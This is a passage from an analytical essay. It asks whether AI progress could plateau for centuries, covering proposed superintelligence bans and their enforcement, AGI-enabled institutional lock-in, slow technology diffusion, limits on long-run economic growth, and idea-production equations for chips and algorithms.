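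The same arithmetic gives a plateau of a few centuries better odds. At the pessimist's exit rate of 1 in 1,300 a year, a ban that has begun has a 79% chance of lasting 300 years. Someone who strongly doubts that a ban would last 3,000 years could therefore still be fairly confident that it would last 300. But this assumes that the exit rate is constant. A pessimist who expects most bans to fail in their first few decades should doubt that a ban would last even 300 years.

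### What a treaty would monitor, and how it could end

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out one of the more detailed plans for a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI system. To verify this, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. This is the mildest kind of ban, since people could keep using today's safe applications.

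The halt would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risks. Other drafts also tie it to a condition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would restrict the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers were confident that they could develop them safely. The preamble to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". If the condition is never met, such a treaty could last indefinitely even though its drafters think of it as temporary. This resembles Barnett's second route, except that nobody has to vote for an extension.

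The treaty could also end in less orderly ways. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions procedures for amending it, settling disputes and withdrawing. A right to withdraw may persuade more states to sign, but it also lets each of them leave. If each of ten powerful states had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one departure would be about 1% a year. At that rate, a departure within a century would be more likely than not. One departure need not end the halt, because the other states could respond with sanctions or restrictions on the departing state's assets. MIRI also warns that states which feared superintelligence might use force to stop others from building it. The treaty is meant to make such force unnecessary, but the possibility of it would still give states a reason to stay.

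Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they admit that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that inspectors may find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. If better methods kept reducing the computation needed for dangerous work, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain the halt, and projects that had been legal for decades would become illegal.

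Even if everybody obeyed a treaty banning superintelligence, it might not preserve a plateau, because AI could transform society without being superintelligent. Today's systems might do so once they are cheap and widely used.

### Bostrom's four difficulties

Bostrom raises four difficulties for the idea that humanity might choose to halt technological development. He is considering all technology, so some of these difficulties would be easier to overcome if the halt applied only to AI.

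For institutions to hold a plateau in place, enough people must first become unwilling to continue technological development, even though it seems inexorable. An accident or mass unemployment might turn people against AI, and they could stop developing it without giving up better medicines or cheaper energy. The halt must also cover the whole world, leaving no country or underground movement able to carry on. This may be feasible while advanced AI needs rare chips and enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Finally, the halt must never be reversed, even over tens of thousands of years. A ban on AI would be little easier to maintain for that long than a ban on technology in general, since one determined government in any century could be enough to end either.

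To enforce a plateau, governments might use mind control to remove the desire for progress, or intensive surveillance to steer the world along a chosen path. But Bostrom points out that such measures might change human life so fundamentally that they would end the plateau. This objection is weaker for an AI plateau, which ends only if AI causes the change. A drug that made everybody content with the technology they had could transform humanity without ending the AI plateau.

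Enforcing the ban through surveillance on a large enough scale would probably require AI. Barnett recalls a scene from one of Bostrom's later papers in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Machines interpret the recordings in real time and refer anything suspicious to human officers. People couldn't do this work unaided. If one officer could watch ten people at a time, a world of eight billion would need 800 million officers on duty, or 2.4 billion in three shifts. AI that did this work would take over much of the world's policing, and that might well change society as deeply as factories did, in which case enforcing the ban would itself end the plateau.

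Governments could avoid this by watching only chip factories and large data centres, which would be enough as long as nobody could build the forbidden AI anywhere else. As computing became cheaper, they would have to watch smaller companies, then universities, and perhaps eventually homes. Bostrom's last difficulty might therefore be minor in a ban's first decades and severe in its second century. Freezing progress in chips as well could postpone the severe stage, but the ban would then have to cover much more of the economy.

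### Institutions that AI could stabilise

AI might be able to keep institutions stable for much longer than people can. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could preserve a set of values or goals indefinitely. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

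Suppose one state or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand that constitution and gives the AGI the goal of enforcing it. Then it gives the AGI control of the police and armed forces, or ensures that all military and police machines will obey the constitution. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places in case some are destroyed. As newer systems learn and change, officials can reload the original to check whether the new ones have drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

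Such a system would watch for rebellion and attempts to build machines loyal to somebody else. It has no built-in end. It could stop if the constitution allowed for its own repeal or if an outside power defeated it, but a world government would have no outside powers. MacAskill thinks two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's machines were faithful to the treaty.

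MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because people in power may be able to change course but never do so. He prefers Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, under which a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a ban could be locked in even if governments were legally free to repeal it every year.

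History contains no institution of this kind, but MacAskill doesn't think this shows that one is impossible. Societies could change for a long time and then stop, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot and stays there. He thinks societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot create institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. New technology, foreign rivals and mistakes have also disrupted their plans. Advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change.

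Most of the causes of institutional change would remain on a plateau. The AGI that MacAskill describes would run a large part of the state, so building it would almost certainly amount to a transition to transformative AI. Some of his other mechanisms for preserving institutions might be available without AGI. A world government could form and face no foreign competition, or weapons could favour defenders so strongly that no country could conquer another, although he notes that past periods of defensive advantage were temporary. If biologists learned to extend life by centuries, the people who signed an AI ban could still be alive to defend it.

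Lasting lock-in might still be possible without AGI, since the argument shows only that AGI would be one way to achieve it. MacAskill himself remarks that the American founders' liberal values have survived for 250 years in modified but recognisable form. But a constitution can survive modification better than a ban can. If judges reinterpret a right to free speech, people still have a version of it, but if they reinterpret a ban on AI to allow one large project, the ban may have failed completely.

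Today's AI might help a little. A government could store a 2026 model with the records of the treaty negotiations and consult it three centuries later about what the signatories meant, which would make their intentions harder to misrepresent. But this wouldn't make anyone obey the treaty, and MacAskill's arrangement relies on AGI for that.

### Buying time to buy more time

MacAskill also describes how a short period of control could grow into a permanent one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government might at first secure its power for only ten years. It could use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He is describing a world with AGI, but a ban might gain strength in a similar way, first by closing laboratories, then dispersing their staff, and later teaching children that such work is shameful.

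Suppose a ban has a 90% chance of surviving each period. The first period lasts ten years, and each later one is twice as long as the one before. The ban then has a 59% chance of surviving the first five periods, which last 310 years, and a 35% chance of surviving ten, which last over 10,000 years. It would still end eventually, because a ban can only last forever if the risk of failure shrinks from one period to the next, even as the periods get longer. If the risk were 10% in the first period and then halved each time, the ban would have an 81% chance of never ending.

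MacAskill's government could plausibly reduce its risk in this way because it would have better AI in every period. A government on a plateau would have banned the most useful tool for doing so. It might even be tempted to break its own ban, since the rulers who most wanted to keep control forever would gain the most from an AGI that enforced their rule. They would also command the inspectors who were supposed to stop anyone from building one.

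### A halt planned as a delay

Some people want a very long but temporary halt. Ord has argued for a "long reflection", in which humanity would take time to think before it began ambitious and irreversible projects such as AGI. Barnett reports that MacAskill once suggested this should perhaps last a million years. He also reports Bostrom's calculation that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* discusses the related aim of keeping options open by delaying events that might force civilisation onto a single path.

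A long reflection would be a plateau for as long as it lasted, but its supporters would hope for a transition at the end. It could fail by ending too early or by never ending. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average exit rate of about 1 in 1.4 million a year. A reflection of one century is far easier to imagine, since a rate of about 0.7% a year would give it the same chance.

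A halt for reflection could also fail to end because nobody knew when the reflection was complete. Engineers could at least try to prove that a machine is safe, but people might never agree that they had thought enough about what humanity should become, and those used to the halt could keep asking to extend it by another century. Longer halts have a deeper problem, because an institution strong enough to hold off AI for a million years would itself be a case of lock-in. Its first leaders would have settled much of humanity's future before the reflection had properly begun.

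## The view that slow change adds up without a decisive transition

On this view, a lasting plateau and a decisive transition are not the only possibilities, because slow change could also transform the world. If the economy keeps growing, with AI as one contributor among many, the world of 2326 could be as strange to us as ours would be to someone from 1726, even though no single year changed very much. A plateau caused by a scientific barrier, a lost skill or a ban could end with an identifiable event, such as someone finding the missing method, rebuilding the industry or defying the treaty. With gradual growth, there might never be such an event.

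### What three centuries of growth would do

An economy growing at a rate g for t years reaches (1 + g)ᵗ times its original size. The table starts from a world output of about $100 trillion a year and keeps the population at eight billion.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 300 years | Output per person after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 4.5 times today's | $56,000 |
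| 1% | 70 years | 20 times today's | $250,000 |
| 2% | 35 years | 380 times today's | $4.8 million |

At 0.5% annual growth, the average person in 2326 would produce about as much as the average person in a rich country does now. That would be a large improvement for most of humanity, but still a plateau, because such a life is already familiar. Growth of 1% is a borderline case. Output per person would rise twentyfold, compared with roughly fifteenfold since 1820, so the change would be on the scale of industrialisation but spread over a longer period. At 2%, the world would become richer by a factor unprecedented in so short a time, and it would be odd to call that a plateau.

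This assumes that a plateau means a steady level and not a steady trend. Baum and colleagues add a third possibility, a steady change in the trend. World population, for example, is rising at a falling rate, so it could "continue" by staying the same, by rising as fast as it does now, or by growing more slowly until it stops. If a plateau means a steady trend, the verdicts on the three growth rates reverse. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, takes 2% as a decent guess for growth in the most developed economies. Growth of 2% would then be business as usual, even though it would change the world the most of the three rates, and 0.5% would be a sharp break with the past two centuries.

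Whether an AI plateau has held also depends on how much of the growth AI causes. Suppose output grows at 2% a year and would have grown at 1.5% without AI. After 300 years, output is 380 times as high, but it would have been 87 times as high anyway, so AI has multiplied it by only about 4.4. Strictly speaking, the AI plateau has held, even though the world has changed beyond recognition since 2026. That seems to be the right answer to a question about AI, but readers who take "plateau" to mean a standstill will be badly misled. In practice, AI's contribution would also be very hard to measure, because after a century or two AI would have helped to design everything else.

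If AI multiplies output by 1 + g every year, and an M-fold gain counts as transformative, the plateau lasts for

T = ln M / ln(1 + g)

years. With g at 0.5% and M at 15, that is 543 years. With M at 30, it is 682. Two historians who agreed on every economic statistic could therefore date the end of the same plateau 139 years apart, because they disagreed about how much change was enough. The exit rate, which suits a treaty that might fail in any year, is not much help here. It would stay at zero for centuries while the world moved steadily towards a line that somebody had to draw.

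### From invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known account of gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that society will take decades to absorb it, as it did with electricity.

They separate four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the slower process in which workplaces, laws and habits change so that people can use it well. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that the earlier steps also depend on the later ones, because developers can improve their methods and products only by learning how these work in real use.

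This feedback is the main reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades. By playing chess against itself, the program AlphaZero became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. But that loop took more than twenty years, because mistakes can kill people and developers had to expand testing cautiously. Other kinds of work have milder versions of this problem. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Companies may refuse to share their data. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies will not allow anyone to speed up a thousandfold.

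People also change their habits slowly, even when a product is free and available everywhere at once. Within two years of the first mass-market release, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that personal computers were expensive and that many of the AI users may have used it only a little. After accounting for these differences, people may even have adopted AI more slowly than personal computers.

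Their more recent work keeps this structure but gives more weight to the possibility that it breaks down. In the keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace. Even if AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a problem to work on, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. They also report a first test in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. A single early test can't support much of a forecast when the technology is improving fast, and they plan to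 repeat it with newer models.

This view allows for a slow transition and does not predict a plateau. The original essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which would leave the world on a plateau by the definition used for transformative AI. But Narayanan's lecture describes AI as a transformative technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution", which would be a slow transition. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't say that progress will stop once society has absorbed the AI they describe. They say that they don't know what comes next, and that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. Their argument is about the next few decades. Applied to three centuries, it supports the view that a transition could happen without a decisive moment much better than the view that no transition will happen.

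### Ability and use in 2026

Software is a good place to look for a gap between what AI can do and what it has changed, because programmers adopted AI early and few regulations restrict them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that write code alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

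AI has increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software that reaches users. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside a developer increased the lines of code by 741%, the number of proposed changes by 65% and the number of releases by 20%. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in the total time people spent on apps. Time spent is an imperfect measure, since people might get more out of the same hours, but the result suggests that many of the extra apps were competing for the same attention.

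Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to "weak links", the steps that people still have to do themselves. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they would be like left and right shoes, and more of one would be useless without more of the other. To see what 0.25 implies, let a be the work AI does and h the work people do, each relative to its starting level, and suppose that the two matter equally. The standard formula for output is then

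Y = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI's work rises by 180% while human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. If AI's work rises without limit, output rises by 26%. Better coding agents could therefore add almost nothing more until the human steps also improved. These figures assume equal weights, but other weights would lead to a similar conclusion. This limit is also why a world might have extremely capable AI and fairly ordinary growth for a long time.

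How long slow change could continue without a decisive transition depends on whether people keep doing the steps that AI has not taken over. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI reduces the work in the middle step, and they argue that greater ability alone will not automate the other two. This is plausible for software firms in 2026, but it is much harder to be confident that people will still be making those decisions in 2326. If AI took them over, the 26% ceiling would no longer apply.

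Job-market evidence points the same way, though less clearly. New York asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor found that by late May 2026 one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Neither figure is fully reliable, because a company has little reason to volunteer on an official form that it replaced people with machines, while in public it may prefer to blame AI for cuts it made to save money. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI for this sort of reason.

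Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI affects jobs mainly by slowing hiring, which layoff figures would miss. Unemployment figures are also a poor guide to transformation over longer periods. Most people in what are now industrial countries once worked on farms, and their descendants found other jobs. An equally deep change could happen again while unemployment stayed low most of the time.

Growth figures would be more informative. *The Great AI Paradox* (2026) quotes Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, who put AI's contribution to American growth in 2025 at "basically zero". Together with the software results, this makes a strong case that AI's economic effects lagged far behind its abilities in 2025 and 2026.

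### Forty years of electric motors

The same evidence also fits a different forecast, in which the effects are large but late. Electric power is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of research by the economic historian Paul David, reports that in 1899 only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. For nearly forty years, electricity had little visible effect on the productivity figures.

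Factory owners delayed partly because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor gained them little as long as they kept the old building and way of working. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more freedom. Firms had to learn by experiment how to do this. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth rose by about five percentage points, and David found that it rose more where firms had installed more electric motors. An extra five points a year for a decade makes an industry 63% more productive than it would otherwise have been.

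Steam took longer to produce economic gains. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain saw these gains only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam made up so little of the economy that even rapid improvement in them had little overall effect.

If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, its effects would become obvious in about 2060. An economist who judged electricity by the statistics of 1900 would have badly underestimated it, and one who judges AI by the statistics of 2026 could make the same mistake. We can't tell from those statistics whether AI is at a plateau or in the early years of a transition.

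A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, makes a related objection. It accepts that effects may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection has some force, because AI might help with the reorganisation that its own use requires, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. If so, the delay could be shorter than forty years, and growth might not return to a familiar rate afterwards.

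Slow diffusion could explain only the early part of a plateau lasting centuries. A delay of forty, sixty or even a hundred years would cover at most a third of a 300-year plateau. Once firms have reorganised and the old managers have retired, something else would have to keep AI from transforming society, such as a limit on what AI can do or a rule against using it.

Steam also weakens the idea that a transition needs a decisive moment. Industrialisation is one of the two changes that define "transformative", yet growth figures for Britain in 1800, had anyone compiled them, would have shown little sign of it. Historians still argue about when it began. If industrialisation was a slow accumulation of changes, then a plateau can end gradually too.

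### Why 2% cannot go on for ten thousand years

Slow growth can make a plateau hard to distinguish from a transition for several centuries, but not forever. Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing at 2% a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

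The argument is older than Karnofsky's essay. *The future of growth* quotes a version by the economist Robin Hanson, who assumed that the world economy would keep doubling every fifteen years and calculated that it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ over ten thousand years. MacAskill, in a 2022 paper on whether the present is an unusually influential time, uses 2% growth for the same period and gets 10¹⁹ times present world output for every atom in the galaxy. Karnofsky's count of atoms would give a figure closer to 10¹⁶, but growth at 2% would make up that thousandfold difference in about 350 years. Slower growth only delays the problem. At 1% a year, output reaches 10⁷⁰ times today's level after about 16,000 years, and at 0.5% after about 32,000.

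The obvious objection is that economic value can grow without using more matter. People pay for songs, software and advice, which use very little, and perhaps they will keep finding better ones. Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* considers this objection. Suppose the best second of somebody's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person who spent the whole year enjoying seconds like that. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach this level in about 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those people's years would have to become about 20 billion times better.

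He doesn't consider this a proof, and in the discussion of *This Can't Go On* he agreed that there must be better ways to estimate the limit than an intuition about economies per atom. But the argument does shift the burden of proof to those who think current growth can continue. Growth of a few per cent a year is only a couple of centuries old, and it seems strange to expect ten thousand more years of it just because it is the trend we know.

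The number of atoms doesn't rule out 300 years of 2% growth, which would be a 380-fold increase, nowhere near 10⁷⁰. Energy is a tighter constraint. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Trouble would come much sooner on Earth, because three centuries at that rate would multiply energy use about 920 times, to roughly a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. So three centuries of 2% growth are possible only if people learn to produce far more with each unit of energy, or move much of their industry into space. Neither is absurd, but a world that had done either would have changed a great deal.

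Karnofsky sees three ways for the present pattern to end: growth could fade, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could speed up until it reaches the limits. He thinks growth is more likely to speed up than fade, because it has accelerated over thousands of years. One curve fitted to that history, by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, implies infinite growth within this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches the limits. Economists dispute whether it is the right kind of curve. If it is, continuity in Baum and colleagues' third sense, in which the trend itself changes steadily, would bring a transition. The transition would be brief by historical standards, since an economy that doubled every year would pass the atom limit within about 250 years.

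Growth can slow without stopping. The argument rules out growth at a constant percentage for millennia, but growth by a constant amount is much easier to sustain. If the world added the same amount every year, equal to 2% of today's output, it would be 7 times as rich after 300 years and 201 times as rich after 10,000. By then its growth rate would have fallen to 0.01% a year, too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Such a world could keep getting richer for a very long time, though for most of that time people would have good reason to think output had plateaued.

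## Whether discovery continues when research effort stops growing

Bostrom and Barnett expect research to keep producing results for as long as people do it. Anyone who expects a technical plateau to last for centuries has to believe that the same effort will produce less and less. Economists have an equation that allows for either outcome, depending mainly on how much harder new ideas become to find and on what happens to research effort. The harder ideas become to find, the sooner growth fades.

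### The idea equation

In its standard form, the equation is

growth rate of A = α × S × A⁻ᵝ

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the units. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the percentage growth they produce halves each time technology doubles. If β is 3, it falls to an eighth with each doubling.

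Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated β for several fields. They calculated research productivity as growth divided by research effort, then divided the rate at which it fell by the rate at which technology grew. For the American economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, roughly the output that a given amount of labour and equipment produces. They measured effort by the effective number of researchers, which is spending on research and similar work divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, that number had risen 23-fold and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Technology grew by about 1.5% a year and research productivity fell by about 5% a year, so β is a little over 3, or 3.4 by their more exact estimate.

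For computer chips, the measure of progress was the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by almost 7% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, and doubling the number of transistors came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it once had. But β is only 0.2, because the technology advanced so much each year.

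Estimates of β for other fields vary widely. Most estimates for crops are between 2.5 and 7.2, but one of the two for cotton is negative, which means research became more productive. Estimates from the growth of companies' sales are close to 1. In two kinds of cancer research, productivity rose for about a decade before it fell. So β describes a field's past behavior and might not stay the same for another three centuries.

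*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* emphasises that growth can continue even though ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology can grow at that rate divided by β. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. After three centuries, that would require almost nine million times today's effort, far more than any human workforce could supply.

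### Three centuries of constant effort

Now suppose that research effort stays at its present level. If technology starts out growing at a rate g, it becomes M times as good after

T = (Mᵝ − 1) / (βg)

years. The table uses rounded figures for the whole economy and Bloom and colleagues' estimates for chips.

| With constant effort | Whole economy (β = 3, growth 1% at first) | Chips (β = 0.2, growth 35% at first) |
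|---|---|---|
| Time to double | 233 years | 2 years |
| Time to improve tenfold | 33,000 years | 8 years |
| Time to improve a thousandfold | 33 billion years | 43 years |
| Improvement after 300 years | 2.2 times | 5 million times |
| Growth rate after 300 years | 0.1% a year | 1.6% a year |

If AI were like the whole economy, constant research effort would produce nearly a plateau. Technology would roughly double in 300 years, and by then it would be improving too slowly for anyone to notice. The rounding makes little difference, since with β at 3.4 and growth starting at 1.5%, the first doubling takes 187 years and a tenfold gain takes 49,000. If AI were like chips, progress would slow noticeably but come nowhere near a plateau. A thousandfold gain would take 43 years, instead of the 20 it would take at a constant 35% a year.

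Technology has no ceiling in either case, because its growth rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, and yearly rates that fall this way add up without limit, as the exit rates did. With constant effort, people would eventually reach every level of technology that physics allows, although this might take longer than the Sun will last.

These estimates assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. The increase may well be smaller, because people who work on the same problem often make the same discoveries. If doubling the workforce raised the flow of ideas by only 41%, the same historical data would imply a β half as large. With β at 1.5 instead of 3, a tenfold gain would take about 2,000 years instead of 33,000. That is still a very long time, but the forecast depends heavily on an assumption that is hard to test.

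### The ceiling when effort shrinks

Research effort might also shrink if investors lose interest, experts retire without successors, or populations decline. Geruso and Spears (2023) describe a path on which births fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350, an average decline of 0.6% a year.

If effort shrinks by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to only a hundred years' worth at today's level. Technology can then never get further than a century of constant effort would have taken it. If effort shrinks at a rate d, the ceiling is

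(1 + βg/d)^(1/β)

times today's level. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, cites a similar result by the economist Charles Jones, in which economic growth ends entirely if the population keeps declining.

| Effort shrinks each year by | Ceiling for the whole economy | Ceiling for chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 times today's level | 1.8 billion times |
| 0.5% | 1.9 times | 760,000 times |
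| 1% | 1.6 times | 33,000 times |
| 2% | 1.4 times | 1,800 times |

Shrinking effort makes a plateau permanent only if a transition requires technology above this ceiling. Suppose that β is 3 and that a transition requires technology twice as good as today's. If effort shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling is 1.6 times today's level and the transition never comes. If it shrinks by 0.4% a year, the ceiling is 2.04 times today's level and the transition comes after almost 700 years. A small difference in how fast effort shrinks can therefore determine whether a plateau is permanent or only very long.

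Nobody knows how much chips would have to improve for a transition to happen. Someone who thinks the answer is between tenfold and a millionfold, with each factor of ten equally likely, should give a permanent plateau a 30% chance if chips can improve at most 33,000-fold. Such a plateau would meet the test for permanence without any ban, because the exit rate would be zero from the start.

But the ceiling exists only if research effort keeps shrinking forever. If effort levels off above zero, even at 1% of today's level, research keeps accumulating without limit.

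### Whether algorithms can improve without more computing

AI improves through better algorithms as well as better chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses estimates of the returns to AI software research, which are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. A return of 1 means that doubling all the research done so far doubles the software's efficiency, which corresponds to a β of 1. In that case, if algorithms start out improving threefold a year, constant effort would take about 8 years to produce a tenfold gain and 900 years to produce a thousandfold gain. If effort shrank by 1% a year, efficiency would never exceed about 110 times today's level.

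Gains in chips and algorithms multiply each other, so the ceiling on their combined gain is the product of their separate ceilings. Suppose a transition requires a millionfold increase in effective computing, meaning computing adjusted for the quality of the software. If research effort shrinks by 1% a year, chips alone can never provide it, because they can improve by a factor of at most 33,000. Chips and algorithms together have a ceiling of about 3.6 million and would pass the millionfold mark in about 150 years. Anyone arguing for a permanent plateau therefore has to account for every input that could still improve.

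This calculation assumes that algorithms improve independently of computing power, which Gundlach and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs. When researchers tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that already had enough memory, its benefits were not obvious, but it became important as models grew. If computing budgets had stopped growing in 2019, the technique would have been much less useful, and researchers might never have noticed its value. With fixed computing budgets, researchers might similarly overlook ideas that would work well at a larger scale.

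On the other hand, Epoch AI argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. AI's abilities had recently improved without much growth in the computing used for training, which better data would explain more easily than larger scale. The evidence that gains depend on scale also has a weakness, because it is extrapolated from small experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times as much computing.

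Some improvements in data would be of limited help on a plateau, though. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed 3% as much computing to train. Distillation greatly reduces the computing needed for an existing ability, but greater ability requires somebody to build a better teacher first.

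### Physical limits on hardware

Chips have an upper limit that the idea equation does not include. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the narrowest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them together also makes a chip harder to cool. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, so it is becoming difficult to keep up the pace by spending more.

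Thermodynamics sets a more basic limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, known as Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one calculation on 16-bit numbers. Chips of this kind could become at most 240,000 times as efficient if each calculation has to erase about a thousand bits, or 24,000 times if it has to erase ten thousand. If efficiency follows the same equation as chip density, engineers would reach these limits in roughly 90 to 160 years with constant effort.

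Even with a steady research effort, ordinary chips would probably stop becoming more energy-efficient long before a 300-year plateau ended, because they erase information as they compute, and each erasure takes a minimum amount of energy. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle do better. People could also keep building more chips and power stations, and find cheaper ways to make both. Total computing could therefore continue to grow, but more slowly, and the energy needed for each computation would no longer fall.

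### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves would quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He accepts that this is physically possible, but argues that its supporters assume such fast and prolonged growth that they need much stronger evidence than they have offered.

He compares discovery to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that using AI researchers would not solve this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

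Thorstad also expects bottlenecks to slow self-improvement, much as weak links hold back software releases. And more computing power may improve performance less than people expect. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reserve modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

Suppose each equal gain in performance requires ten times as much computing, and chips improve as the table shows for constant research effort. The first three gains would take 43 years, the next three another 170, and the three after that about 675 more. Progress could then look like a plateau even while chips improved a billionfold, if physical limits allowed such chips.

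But Thorstad is arguing mainly about speed. He remarks that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. That is far too slow for the sudden explosion he criticises, but over centuries it would still end the plateau. His bottlenecks also matter less over such a period, since many of them, such as opening mines and building factories, are tasks that take time. So one can agree with most of his paper and still expect transformative AI by 2400.

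The fishing argument is harder to answer, because β measures this effect, and the effect persists however long people wait. Supporters of fast growth don't deny it, but reply that their models already include diminishing returns and that the outcome depends on whether AI can increase research effort quickly enough to overcome them.

### When AI does the research

So far research effort has been a number that people set by hiring and funding researchers. If AI does the research, better technology also means more effort. Suppose that effort grows in proportion to A. The idea equation becomes

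growth rate of A = g × A^(1−β)

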